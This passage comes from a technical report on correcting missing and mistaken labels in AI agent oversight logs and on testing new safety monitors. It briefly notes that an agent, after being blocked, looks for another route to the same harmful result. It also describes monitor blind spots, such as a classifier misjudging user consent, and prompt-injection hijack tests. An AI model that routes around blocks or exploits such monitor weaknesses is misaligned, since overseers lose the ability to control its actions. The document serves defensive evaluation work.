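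Some disagreements remain even when reviewers agree on the facts. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) describes a performer who asks an AI agent to send show dates to a booking agent. The AI agent also sends the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. A human annotator and an AI judge agreed on what was sent, but the annotator considered the extra details outside the permission, while the judge treated them as harmless context. The instruction was vague, so asking more people would not reveal a right answer.

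People also apply different standards. Yan distinguishes whether a task authorized an action from whether the user wanted the assistant to do that kind of thing. Among participants who decided every action, most approved the call to the airport but only 21% approved a public post saying the user was traveling, though the task called for neither. Approving the airport call was a mistake if the label is meant to record authorization, but it may have been right if the label is meant to record what users would accept.

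Labels could be clearer if reviewers answered separate questions, such as whether the user authorized the action and whether it would cause damage that is hard to undo. Salerno and colleagues also recommend distinguishing a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach, and not treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. But asking for too much detail would introduce new errors. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labeled 50 unsafe agent runs. Their labels matched the final ones 85% of the time on the kind of harm, but only 67% on how the agent had failed.

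This limits which findings from the cell images apply to agent review. The arithmetic of voting applies wherever there is a right answer. Reviewers of agent actions will probably also miss a larger share of harm when it is rare, though the size of the effect may differ. Feedback and recalibration depend on known answers, so on contested actions they would teach reviewers to agree with whoever wrote the answers. A team should therefore use clear cases as seeded items and treat the catch rate as a measure of how well reviewers stop clear harm, since they probably catch less of the subtle kind.

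## Correcting logs already collected

Better reviewing improves only future labels. A developer who already has a log can try to correct it with statistical methods from fields such as lending and medicine. Most of these methods compensate for missing labels but assume the existing ones are correct. When applied to reviewers' verdicts, they can at best estimate what a reviewer would have decided about an unreviewed action, including any mistakes the reviewer would have made. Researchers have tested these methods on loan applications, medical records and hotline calls, so any claim about how well they would work on agent logs is an inference.

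### Weighting the reviewed actions

In the audit examples, each sampled action had a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. Inverse probability weighting applies the same kind of weight, 1 / P(*S* = 1 | *X*), to the actions that reviewers saw. The developer sets these chances in advance in an audit, but for an old log has to work them out from the monitor's escalation rule or estimate them with a model that predicts which actions the monitor escalated.

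Suppose an old monitor escalated a random share of each type of action:

| Type | Actions | Chance of review | Reviewed | Denied | Weight | Weighted denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Scripts | 4,000 | 10% | 400 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| File edits | 20,000 | 1% | 200 | 2 | 100 | 200 |

Reviewers denied 72 of the 1,100 actions they saw, or 6.5%. The weighted total is 500 denials in 25,000 actions, so reviewers would have denied an estimated 2.0% if they had seen every action.

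As in the audits, large weights make the estimate less precise. Here, two denied file edits account for 200 of the 500 weighted denials. Statisticians summarize this loss of precision with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is 306 here, so the 1,100 reviews give an estimate roughly as precise as 306 equally weighted reviews would.

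If the monitor had never escalated file edits, there would be no reviewed edits to weight. The weighted total would be 300, and the estimate would omit 20,000 actions. With a fixed threshold, each action's probability of review is either one or zero, so every reviewed action has a weight of one and weighting doesn't change the log.

A developer who estimates the chances of review with a model may not notice this. The model might estimate a 40% chance for an action just above the threshold, although the real chance was 100%. That action would then get a weight of 2.5 and represent actions below the threshold, which may carry quite different risks.

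### Adding predictions to the weights

A doubly robust estimate combines weighting with a model that predicts the missing verdicts. Let *m*(*X*) be the predicted chance of denial, *e*(*X*) the chance of review, and *Y* = 1 if the reviewer denied the action. The estimated denial rate is the average, over all actions, of:

*m*(*X*) + (*S* / *e*(*X*)) × (*Y* − *m*(*X*))

The first term is the prediction. The second uses the reviewed actions to correct it, and is zero for an unreviewed action. Suppose the model predicts that reviewers would deny 3% of file edits, or 600 of the 20,000. It predicts six denials among the 200 reviewed edits, but reviewers denied only two. The difference of −4, multiplied by the weight of 100, lowers the estimate by 400, from 600 to the correct 200.

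The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the chances of review are right, but neither helps where nobody reviewed anything. If nobody had reviewed any file edits, the estimate would stay at 600, and nothing in the log would show that it was three times too high.

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, point out that both methods also become unstable when the chance of a label is merely close to zero or one. They expect this wherever people or programs apply a threshold, as when doctors test only patients with particular symptoms.

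### Filling in the missing labels

A developer can give the unlabeled cases *pseudo-labels*, which are labels supplied by a model, instead of weighting the labeled ones. Lenders do this for rejected applicants in several ways. The crudest is to record them all as defaulters. Another is to train a model on accepted applicants, score the rejected ones, and record everyone above a cutoff as a defaulter. In *parceling*, the lender divides rejected applicants into bands by score and assigns labels at random within each band, at a default rate it chooses. It can set that rate higher than the rate for accepted applicants with similar scores, to allow for hidden reasons behind the rejections.

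A developer could use parceling on allowed actions, but would have to guess how often reviewers would have denied them. If reviewers denied 2% of the lowest-scored escalated actions, the developer might assume a rate of 1% just below the threshold and mark 100 of 10,000 unreviewed actions "unsafe" at random. The developer couldn't confirm the 1% from the log or tell from the random labels which of the 10,000 actions deserved denial.

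Pseudo-labels can still help adjust a system as a whole. *SR-Fraud* (2026) replayed payment data through a fraud detection system that used inferred labels for blocked transactions. The system's recall was 12.3 percentage points higher than a fixed model's, compared with 15.0 points higher when it had the true labels. The paper cautions that this agreement does not establish the true label of any individual blocked transaction.

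### A lending test with randomly accepted applicants

Studies of reject inference often test their methods on accepted applicants, which cannot show whether the labels for rejected applicants were accurate. *Fighting Sampling Bias*, by Nikita Kozodoi and colleagues, used better data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had accepted 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally have turned down. The rest of the data covered 39,579 accepted and 18,047 rejected applicants, with 2,409 recorded features. Among applicants accepted in the usual way, 39% fell at least three months behind on repayment, compared with 66% in the random sample.

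Bias-aware self-learning is a cautious form of pseudo-labeling. It first discards the rejected applicants who least resemble accepted ones, because predictions about them are unreliable. It also discards those who most resemble accepted ones, because they add little information. A simple model then scores a random sample of the rest and labels only the applicants with the most extreme scores. The lender trains a more powerful model on the enlarged dataset and repeats the process until its estimated performance stops improving.

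They compared the methods by the default rate among the applicants each model ranked safest, averaged over policies that accept between 20% and 40% of applicants:

| Training method | Default rate among those accepted |
|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | 23.9% |
| Label all rejected applicants as defaulters | 31.4% |
| Parceling | 24.0% |
| Inverse probability weighting | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 22.1% |

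Even the best method lowered the default rate by less than two percentage points, and two of the four corrections did no better than ignoring rejected applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues also found that labeling a small, carefully chosen group worked better than labeling everyone, because the harm from wrong pseudo-labels outweighed the benefit of more representative data.

Correcting the evaluation of a model helped more. The researchers gave each rejected applicant a random label, drawn according to the default risk predicted by an earlier model, and calculated the new model's performance on accepted and rejected applicants together. They repeated this with new labels and averaged the results. When they checked the estimates against the randomly accepted applicants, the typical error in the default rate was 1.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 when they ignored rejected applicants, 3.2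 with weighting and 11.7 with a doubly robust estimate. They had to adapt the doubly robust method to lending, which may partly explain its poor result.

They also estimated what these improvements would be worth to a lender, using assumed loan sizes and interest rates. Better training increased profit by as much as 2.1 cents per dollar lent. Using better evaluation to choose how many applicants to accept increased it by as much as 5.7 cents.

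A developer could evaluate a new monitor in the same way, by converting the old monitor's scores into probabilities and using them to draw random labels for unreviewed actions. If the old monitor rated one type of data theft as harmless, nearly all the labels drawn for it would be "safe", and a new monitor that caught it would appear to be raising false alarms. Kozodoi and colleagues could check their estimates because Monedo had made some loans at random. A developer could use an audit sample for the same check.

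### Labels from agreement among experts

De-Arteaga and colleagues counted hotline workers' confident dismissals as correct when testing a model, and they also proposed training on such decisions. They first train a model to predict the experts' decisions. If the predicted chance that an expert would investigate a case is below a small cutoff, such as 5%, the researchers add the case to the training data with the expert's decision as its label. For other cases, they use the observed outcome where there is one, and they can weight those cases to correct the remaining bias.

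A model can predict experts' decisions confidently even when the experts disagree. At a child maltreatment hotline, for example, one worker might take most of the night calls and always dismiss a certain kind. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) therefore estimated how much each prediction would change if one worker's decisions counted slightly more. They accepted a prediction as evidence of agreement only if it did not depend on one or a few workers. This method can estimate agreement even though only one worker handled each call.

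The researchers applied the method to 46,544 calls to the Allegheny County hotline. A model trained only on whether children were later removed from home gave low priority to many cases that investigators considered serious for other reasons. Adding the agreed decisions made the model more precise at finding cases where investigators confirmed the allegations or offered the family services, and it still predicted removals about as well. The researchers could measure this only for calls that workers had chosen to investigate.

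The method relies on experts being right when they agree, which their decisions alone cannot confirm. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on real emergency department records, with 20 simulated experts deciding which patients needed priority. A model trained on observed outcomes had an AUC of 0.795. Adding the decisions experts agreed on raised the AUC to 0.816 when half the experts dismissed every woman, because the experts then disagreed about women and the method excluded those decisions. When all 20 dismissed every woman, the AUC fell to 0.602 because the method included their shared bias as if it were expertise.

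Rubber-stamping produces the same kind of agreement. Suppose a developer treats a type of action as agreed to be safe if reviewers approve it more than 95% of the time. If reviewers catch 15% of harmful actions and wrongly deny 2% of harmless ones, a type qualifies when fewer than 23% of its actions are harmful. If they caught 80% of harmful actions, a type would qualify only when fewer than 4% were harmful. Careless reviewers therefore appear to agree that more types of action are safe, including much more dangerous ones. Checking each reviewer's influence doesn't expose the problem, because no single reviewer is responsible for the approvals.

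A more cautious developer could accept as labels only the denials that reviewers agree on, but no type of action would qualify, because reviewers with a 15% catch rate never deny more than 15% of any type. The method also can't label actions that the monitor allowed on its own, because there are no human decisions about them to predict.

### When unlabeled cases count as negative

Some medical datasets record untested patients as healthy, much as a developer might label every allowed action safe. If doctors test one group of patients less often, a model trained on these data will underestimate illness in that group. Chang and Wiens address this with *expectation-maximization*, a procedure that alternates between guessing the missing labels and retraining the model on those guesses.

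They first train a model on tested patients to predict illness, and a second model to predict each patient's chance of being tested. The procedure then repeats two steps:

1. Keep the test result for each tested patient, and give each untested patient the first model's predicted probability as a pseudo-label.
2. Retrain the first model to minimize *L*(*Q*, *m*) + *Q* × *L*(*R*, *e* × *m*), summed over all patients.

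Here *m* is the model's new prediction, *Q* is the test result or pseudo-label, and *e* is the estimated chance of a test. *R* is the recorded label, which is zero for an untested patient. *L* is the standard penalty for a wrong probability. The first part keeps the prediction close to *Q*. The second part uses the fact that a patient has a positive record only if they are both ill and tested, which has probability *e* × *m*.

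Suppose an untested patient has a pseudo-label of 40%. If the patient had a 90% chance of being tested, the prediction that minimizes the penalty is about 30%. If the chance was 10%, it is 39%. Patients whom doctors rarely test therefore move up the ranking relative to those they usually test. If the chance was zero, the prediction stays at 40%, so the procedure adds no information to the pseudo-label.

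The benefit depended on the data. In one simulation, doctors tested a quarter of patients and were twice as likely to test one group as the other. The method's median AUC was 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that counted untested patients as healthy. Ignoring untested patients did better, at 0.815, although Chang and Wiens found that their method usually had a smaller performance gap between groups when overall AUCs were similar. They also imposed simulated testing decisions on real records of 5,301 hospital patients to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Among the methods that lacked some labels, theirs had the highest median AUC, at 0.620, compared with 0.633 for a model that had every label.

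In an oversight log with a fixed threshold, *e* is zero for every unreviewed action, so the method could not improve on its first guesses. It also assumes that tests are accurate, but a careless reviewer's approval resembles a test that misses most cases of a disease. For imperfect tests, Chang and Wiens suggest counting a case as tested only if someone has confirmed its label. A developer who did this would treat most ordinary approvals as missing labels.

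### What the German bank's data could not determine

Some methods try to correct for unrecorded information, such as a loan officer's private impression of an applicant. They let the chance of acceptance depend on whether the applicant would repay, even among applicants with identical records. To estimate that dependence, the analyst needs a *shadow variable*, a recorded fact that helps predict repayment but has no separate effect on acceptance.

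For each possible strength, the analyst can calculate weights for the accepted applicants. If the strength is right, the shadow variable's weighted average among them should match its known average among all applicants. When the shadow variable barely predicts repayment, nearly every strength passes this check.

Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, found this problem in a correction he and colleagues published in 2013. A German bank had received 9,780 credit applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. The original analysis used the number of months at the current address as its shadow variable because it seemed to have the least influence on acceptance. But this variable also had almost no relation to default, with a test statistic of 0.33, far below Bücker's standard of 10.

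The 2013 estimate implied that the odds of acceptance were 939 times as high for someone who would repay as for someone with the same record who would not. Bücker's reanalysis gives a range from 1.6 to about 630,000 times, and he does not claim exact 95% coverage for it. We therefore cannot tell from the bank's data whether hidden information influenced acceptance slightly or almost completely determined it.

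Ordinary weighting also worked badly on these data. The bank accepted 63.4% of existing customers but 6.5% of new ones, and one accepted applicant had a weight of 307. After weighting, the 4,000 accepted applications had an effective sample size of 342. Dropping the 3,872 new customers would have made the weights more stable, but they were the people the bank knew least about.

None of the bank's 13 recorded characteristics was a usable shadow variable. Bücker found the same in 1.8 million Lending Club applications from 2014 and proved why this should be expected. A lender that builds a scorecard to predict default will use any characteristic that improves the prediction, so that characteristic affects who gets a loan. An exception is a characteristic that predicts default only in a way the scorecard cannot represent, for instance when both very low and very high values are risky but the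 scorecard can only add or subtract points in proportion to the value.

A developer will probably have even more trouble finding a shadow variable, because a language model can represent many more patterns than a scorecard. The developer doesn't need one if the log records everything that determined which actions received a verdict, because the verdicts are then missing at random.

### Using differences between reviewers

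Random assignment of cases to decision-makers can reveal something about hidden information without a shadow variable. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) treats the assigned decision-maker as an *instrument*, a variable that affects whether a label exists but is unrelated to what the label would be.

In the earlier bail example, a strict judge saw 600 composed and 400 agitated defendants with identical records, and 22% of the 1,000 would miss court if released. Suppose two more lenient judges each receive 1,000 defendants with the same mix:

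| Judge | Composed released | Agitated released | Total released | Missed court | Extra missed dates per extra release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 25% | 640 | 94 | – |
| Lenient to both groups | 100% | 35% | 740 | 116 | 22 / 100 = 22% |
| Lenient mainly to the agitated | 95% | 75% | 870 | 177 | 83 / 230 = 36% |

Comparing the strict judge with the first lenient judge gives the right answer of 22%, although the records do not show who was agitated. With the second lenient judge, the same calculation gives 36%, because most of the extra people released were agitated. The general formula is:

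P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) = Cov(*SY*, *Z* | *X*) / Cov(*S*, *Z* | *X*)

*Z* is a number that identifies the decision-maker, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. With two decision-makers, the formula reduces to the last column of the table.

It requires that cases with the same record be assigned to decision-makers at random, that the decision-makers differ in strictness, and that every kind of case have some chance of a label. The decision-maker must affect only whether a label exists, not what it is. Hidden traits that affect the outcome must also not affect how much the decision-makers differ. The first lenient judge meets this condition by releasing ten percentage points more of each group than the strict judge, but the second does not. Chen and colleagues consider it too strong for many real settings. Without it, the judges' records still limit the answer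 to a range. In this example, the range is 17.7% to 30.7% if the only judges are the strict one and the second lenient one.

The approach was tested on 10,459 home loans whose repayment outcomes were known. The test simulated ten loan officers and hid the labels of applicants they rejected. Inverse probability weighting was about as accurate as no correction. A model trained to do well across the whole range of possible answers was more accurate, and its advantage grew as hidden information influenced the officers' decisions more. It was more accurate than the exact formula even when the formula's conditions held, possibly because the ratio is difficult to estimate.

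In an oversight log, reviewers can serve as an instrument for the outcomes of actions, but not for their own verdicts, because each reviewer determines the verdict. If a central team assigns escalated actions to reviewers at random, a lenient reviewer lets some actions run that a strict one would have stopped, and the developer can see what damage followed. Careless approvals are poor labels, but they leave more outcomes to observe, provided that someone notices the damage. The method would not work for a product in which users approve their own agents' actions, because nobody assigns actions to those users at random.

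To make up for missing verdicts, the developer instead needs sessions that were randomly assigned to different monitors. A company that has tested a new threshold may already have these. If the monitor escalates actions that score 60 or more in a random half of sessions, and 70 or more in the other half, actions scoring from 60 to 69 have a 50% chance of review. Each of their verdicts can then be given a weight of two. Actions that score below 60 still have no verdicts.

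### Correcting the verdicts themselves

The reviewers' own mistakes need a separate correction. If the developer has measured the catch rate *r* and the false denial rate *f*, the earlier formula for the denial rate *q* can be reversed to estimate the share of actions that are harmful:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the earlier comparison, reviewers denied 2.96% of file deletions and 2.3% of scripts. The catch rates were 50% for deletions and 5% for scripts, and the false denial rate was 2%. With these rates, the formula gives the correct shares of harmful actions, 2% of deletions and 10% of scripts. If the developer used a single catch rate of 15% for both, the estimates would be 7.4% and 2.3%, which would still wrongly rank deletions above scripts. The developer therefore needs seeded items of each type.

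The correction also magnifies small errors when reviewers perform poorly. For scripts, *r* − *f* is only three percentage points, so an error of 0.1 points in the denial rate changes the estimate of harm by 3.3 points. Measuring the denial rate with a standard error of 0.1 points would take about 22,000 reviews.

An estimate for a whole type of action does not identify which approved actions were harmful, so the developer can replace the label "safe" on each approved action with a probability of harm, (1 − *r*)*p* / (1 − *q*), and train on that. For approved scripts, this probability is 9.7%.

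| Method | What the log must contain |
|---|---|
| Inverse probability weighting | A known or estimable chance of review for every action, always above zero |
| Doubly robust estimate | The same chances, plus enough reviewed actions to predict verdicts |
| Reject inference | Full records of unreviewed actions, and reviewed actions similar enough to label them |
| Expert agreement | Human decisions that are correct whenever reviewers agree, with each reviewer's identity |
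| Expectation-maximization | Accurate labels, and a chance of review above zero |
| Shadow variable | A recorded fact that predicts the label but does not affect selection |
| Differences between reviewers | Random assignment, each reviewer's identity, and the outcomes of approved actions |
| Correction of verdicts | Catch and false denial rates for each type of action |

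## Testing a new monitor before it replaces the old one

A developer who has trained a new monitor still has to test whether it is better than the old one, and this testing deserves at least as much care as the training. In the lending study by Kozodoi and colleagues, better evaluation was worth more to the lender than better training. The log is the most convenient source of test cases, but its missing and mistaken labels distort tests as well as training. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core difficulty, which is that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that the new system is supposed to improve.

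### Agreement with past reviewers

The easiest test is to compare the new monitor's decisions with the reviewers' verdicts. In the running example, a monitor that allows everything agrees with the reviewers on 97.6% of the 2,000 escalated actions. A perfect monitor, which blocks only the 60 harmful actions, agrees on just 95.5%, because it blocks the 51 harmful actions the reviewers approved and allows the 39 harmless ones they denied.

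Looking only at the 48 actions the reviewers denied doesn't help. The perfect monitor blocks nine of them, so it appears to miss four-fifths of the "unsafe" cases.

The disagreements are still useful as a list of cases to recheck. Someone who carefully judged the 90 actions on which the perfect monitor and the reviewers differ would find the monitor right every time. Rechecking these takes far less work than relabeling all 2,000, although it can't reveal harm that a monitor and the reviewers both missed.

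Even if the reviewers' verdicts were correct, the actions they reviewed would be a poor test of a new monitor. In the artificial example by Valdrighi and colleagues, every action is harmful, but reviewers see only shell commands, a tenth of the total. The monitor has one adjustable number, and its correct value is 0. Raising it to 5 cuts the average penalty on shell commands from 0.69 to 0.007 but increases the average penalty over all actions from 0.69 to 4.5. A developer who tested only on the reviewed actions would therefore choose the worst monitor available.

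### Contraction

It would be more useful to know how much damage would have occurred if the new monitor had been making the decisions. When an action ran, the developer may know whether it did damage. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced contraction, a method that uses such outcomes to compare a model with human decision-makers without guessing what would have happened in the cases they stopped. For reviewers who receive escalated actions at random, it works like this:

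1. Find the most lenient reviewer, and take the actions that this reviewer approved.
2. Rank those actions by the new monitor's score.
3. Remove actions from the top of the ranking, as if the monitor had blocked them, until the total number stopped matches a stricter reviewer's. The lenient reviewer's own denials count toward the total.
4. Count the remaining actions that did damage, and compare that number with the damaging actions the stricter reviewer approved.

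Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 escalated actions, of which about 30 would do damage.

| Who decides | Stopped | Ran | Ran and did damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 10 | 990 | 27 |
| Stricter reviewer | 50 | 950 | 18 |
| Lenient reviewer, then the new monitor | 50 | 950 | 10 |

The new monitor removes 40 of the 990 actions that the lenient reviewer approved, and 17 of those 40 had done damage. Ten damaging actions remain, compared with 18 under the stricter reviewer. Both stopped 50 actions in total, so the monitor did not do better by blocking more.

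With samples this small, the advantage could be luck. If the monitor and the stricter reviewer were equally good, a gap of eight or more would still appear about one time in eight. Ten times as many actions at the same rates would show whether the advantage is real, but few companies will have that many. In OpenAI's snapshot, people decided three of every 10,000 actions, so collecting 20,000 reviewed actions would take about 67 million proposed actions.

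The calculation also assumes that the new monitor would have blocked the ten actions the lenient reviewer denied. The developer can check this by having the monitor score them. If it would have allowed two of the ten, at most two more damaging actions would have run, bringing the total to no more than 12, which is still below 18.

Many logs already contain approvals from reviewers who rubber-stamp. These approvals make bad training labels, but they are useful for testing a new monitor. Suppose 30 of 1,000 actions would cause damage. A reviewer who approves all 1,000 adds 30 wrong "safe" labels to the training data, but every action runs, so the developer can compare any monitor's decisions, at any level of strictness, with what happened. If a careful reviewer stops all 30 damaging actions, the log records no damage to test the monitor against.

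Like the earlier method based on differences between reviewers, contraction works only if actions are assigned to reviewers at random, the reviewers differ in strictness, and someone notices when an approved action does damage. The most lenient reviewer must also have handled many actions. The developer can test only a monitor that blocks at least as large a share of actions as that reviewer did, and the result applies only to the kinds of action the old monitor escalated.

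Contraction counts a blocked action as damage avoided, which creates a further problem for agents that does not arise with bail decisions. After a block, Claude Code looks for another route, which may do the same damage. Measuring how often this happens requires a live trial.

Chen and colleagues call contraction a heuristic and use random assignment to estimate the missing labels. *Evaluating Decision Makers over Selectively Labelled Data* (Laine, Hyttinen and Mathioudakis, 2020) uses causal modeling for the same kind of comparison. D'Amour credits Ben-Michael and colleagues with clarifying and improving the existing heuristics and applying their own methods to a real criminal justice setting.

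### Best-case and worst-case results

When labels stay missing, the developer can calculate the new monitor's best and worst possible results. In the running example, suppose careful people have relabeled the 2,000 escalated actions, and the new monitor flags 54 of the 60 harmful ones. It also flags 500 of the 98,000 actions that the old monitor allowed.

| What the developer knows about the 98,000 | Lowest possible miss rate | Highest possible miss rate |
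|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1% | 99.9% |
| 25 of the 500 flagged actions are harmful | 7.1% | 99.9% |
| Also, 1,000 random audits of the other 97,500 found no harm | 7.1% | 79% |

The best case in the first row assumes that all 500 flagged actions are harmful and the other 97,500 are harmless, and the worst case assumes the reverse. The last row uses the earlier result that a clean audit of 1,000 actions rules out only harm rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 292 of the 97,500 actions would be harmful, more than three times the 85 harmful actions that people have found. The example contains 100 harmful actions in total, so the true miss rate is 21%, but the developer can't learn that from this evidence.

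A developer needs much less information to decide which monitor is better, because only the actions on which the two disagree need labels. Both monitors allow the 97,500 actions, so any harm among them counts equally against both. The new monitor flags 25 harmful actions that the old one allowed and allows six that the old one flagged, so it flags 19 more overall.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show what a developer can conclude when some of those labels are missing too. They take up a question from discrimination law, which is whether another algorithm could be more accurate for two groups of people without treating the groups less equally. They prove that it is enough to check the case where every missing label agrees with the current algorithm's decision. This case makes the current algorithm look as good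 as possible, so an alternative that still beats it is better whatever the missing labels are. When such an alternative exists, they show how to construct it and how large an improvement it guarantees.

Suppose the old monitor allows all 1,000 actions of some type and the new one blocks them all. People have labeled 700 of them and found 600 harmful. The worst case for the new monitor is that the 300 unlabeled actions are all harmless, as the old monitor's decisions imply. Even then, the new monitor makes 400 mistakes and the old one makes 600, so the new one makes fewer mistakes in every case. If people had labeled only 400 actions and found 350 harmful, the new monitor could have made as many as 650 mistakes against the old one's 350, and the comparison would be undecided. For a single type of action, the new monitor is certain to make fewer mistakes only if the number of labels that contradict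 the old one is more than half the total number of actions, including unlabeled ones.

That standard treats a missed harmful action and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is 50 times as bad, blocking is better by the same arithmetic once people have found harm in 2% of all actions of that type, or 20 of the 1,000. Liu and colleagues prove their theorem only for errors that are equally bad. The theorem also requires every kind of case to have some labels of each sort, so it doesn't cover a log from a fixed escalation threshold.

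### Limiting how different the unlabeled actions can be

A developer can narrow the range between best and worst case by assuming that unlabeled actions are not too different from labeled ones. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops this approach for settings such as bail and lending, where past decision-makers may have used information missing from the records. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, applies it to a model's largest errors, using conditional value-at-risk, the average penalty over the worst share of cases, such as the worst 5%. This measure suits monitors because a few bad misses can matter more than the average.

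An example adapted from Mansouri shows why a log may not be enough to tell which monitor is better. People label a quarter of a group of similar actions and find half of those harmful. A monitor that allows the whole group and one that blocks it are each wrong about half of the labeled actions. If every unlabeled action is harmless, the average error over the half of all the actions where each monitor does worst is 0.25 for the monitor that allows and 1 for the one that blocks. If every unlabeled action is harmful, the two figures swap.

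Mansouri assumes that, among cases with the same recorded features, the odds of harm for labeled and unlabeled cases differ by at most a factor of Γ. If 10% of the labeled cases are harmful and Γ is 2, between 5.3% and 18.2% of the unlabeled ones are harmful. The developer has to choose Γ from outside knowledge, because it can't be estimated from the log.

More data of the same kind reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. In Mansouri's simulations, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases reduced the average width of the calculated range from 0.614 to 0.147. Even unlimited data would leave a width of 0.095.

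Ignoring the missing labels can also change which model looks best. Mansouri compared three models on LendingClub applications from 2012. Among people who received loans, one model had the lowest tail risk, at 0.661. When Mansouri estimated the risk for all applicants, the same model had the highest, at 0.813, compared with 0.733 and 0.805 for the other two. That estimate relies heavily on extrapolation, because nearly half the applicants had credit scores at which LendingClub made no loans.

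A second test used loans with known outcomes and hid about 55% of them. When Mansouri assumed that hidden cases were like visible ones with the same features, all 120 comparisons produced a ranking, but 16 were wrong. With Γ set to its true value of 3, the method ranked 37 of the 60 pairs at the stricter tail level, all correctly, and left 23 undecided. A developer who gets an undecided result at least knows to collect more labels.

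Mansouri's calculation also identifies which labels to collect. A label is most useful when the answer is uncertain and would greatly change the size of the model's error. When Mansouri chose cases this way, recovering about 16% of the hidden labels removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, compared with 16% of the ambiguity when cases were chosen at random. Targeted labels complement a random audit but don't replace it, because the method requires every kind of case to have already had some chance of being labeled.

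Tail risk is a poor measure on its own. A model that answered 50% for every case would have had a lower tail risk than the models Mansouri trained, but would be useless for making decisions.

### What the tests of auto mode measured

Anthropic published three results for auto mode's two-stage classifier at launch. The intervals here are for chance variation only.

| Test cases | Number | Result | 95% interval |
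|---|---|---|---|
| Real dangerous actions | 52 | 17% missed | 9% to 30% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed | 4.4% to 7.3% |
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 10,000 | 0.4% blocked | 0.3% to 0.5% |

The result for real dangerous actions matters most but is the least precise. Collecting more cases in the same way would narrow the interval but still leave out harm that nobody noticed. The classifier may also do worse on new cases, because Anthropic tuned its first stage on this set.

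These 52 cases also influenced other design choices, though in a set this small a handful of actions can decide a comparison. Adding the second stage raised the miss rate on them from 6.6% to 17%, a difference of five or six actions, but reduced the number of ordinary actions blocked from 850 to about 40 in 10,000. Anthropic also found that the classifier did worse on this set when it received the agent's prose and tool results.

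In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as having the user's consent. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. To measure this weakness, a test set needs requests that come close to authorizing the dangerous action, because destructive commands that nobody asked for would not expose it.

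Among the flagged sessions that Anthropic regraded, 6.3% of the manually approved ones and 2.4% of the auto mode ones contained serious unrequested harm, meaning harm that scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7. The manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

Because these are shares of flagged sessions, they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 auto mode sessions, and the pipeline flagged 63 with serious harm in each group. If it also flagged 937 harmless manual sessions and 2,562 harmless auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. This could happen if auto mode sessions run longer and so give the pipeline more chances to flag something harmless. Anthropic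 could test this explanation by publishing the number of flagged and unflagged sessions in each mode.

Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, so the manual sessions may have had more opportunities for production-level harm. Randomly assigning sessions to the two modes would remove that difference.

The number of denials is even weaker evidence, because it includes false alarms. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto, a customer, included a denial, and takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful. But with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one denial.

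Synthetic attacks can include kinds of harm that nobody has noticed in real logs. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted such attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then retested it on a separate set that Anthropic never saw. The classifier caught about half the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure includes the attacks Anthropic had worked with. If the separate set also started at 12%, its miss rate would have fallen to about 8%. Anthropic cautions that the 7% does not apply to real traffic.

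Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 scenarios in which planted instructions try to hijack the agent, running each one ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks bypassed, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The ten runs of each scenario are also not independent. If all ten runs of a scenario always gave the same result, no successes in 72 scenarios would rule out only success rates above about 4%.

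### A release procedure

No single test covers everything a developer needs to know, so the developer should set aside several test sets before training begins and keep them out of training and tuning.

| Test set | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit sample of unreviewed actions | False alarms, and an upper limit on missed harm | Most rare harm |
| Known harmful actions from incidents, audits and rechecked denials | Miss rate for each type of harm | Harm that nobody noticed |
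| Attacks that an outside team keeps secret | Misses on unfamiliar kinds of harm | How common such harm is in real use |
| Actions on which the old and new monitors disagree | Which monitor is better | Harm that both monitors miss |

To collect disagreements, the developer can run the new monitor in the background while the old one still makes the decisions. People then label the actions on which the two differ, without knowing which monitor flagged each one. The developer can mix seeded items in with these actions to measure the labelers' catch rate. If there are too many disagreements to label, a random sample is enough, as long as the developer records each action's chance of selection.

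The set of known harmful actions should be much larger than 52. Measuring a miss rate of about 17% to within five percentage points takes about 220 cases, or about 220 of each type of harm if the developer wants that precision for each type. Even a monitor that catches all 100 cases in a test could have a true miss rate of up to 3%.

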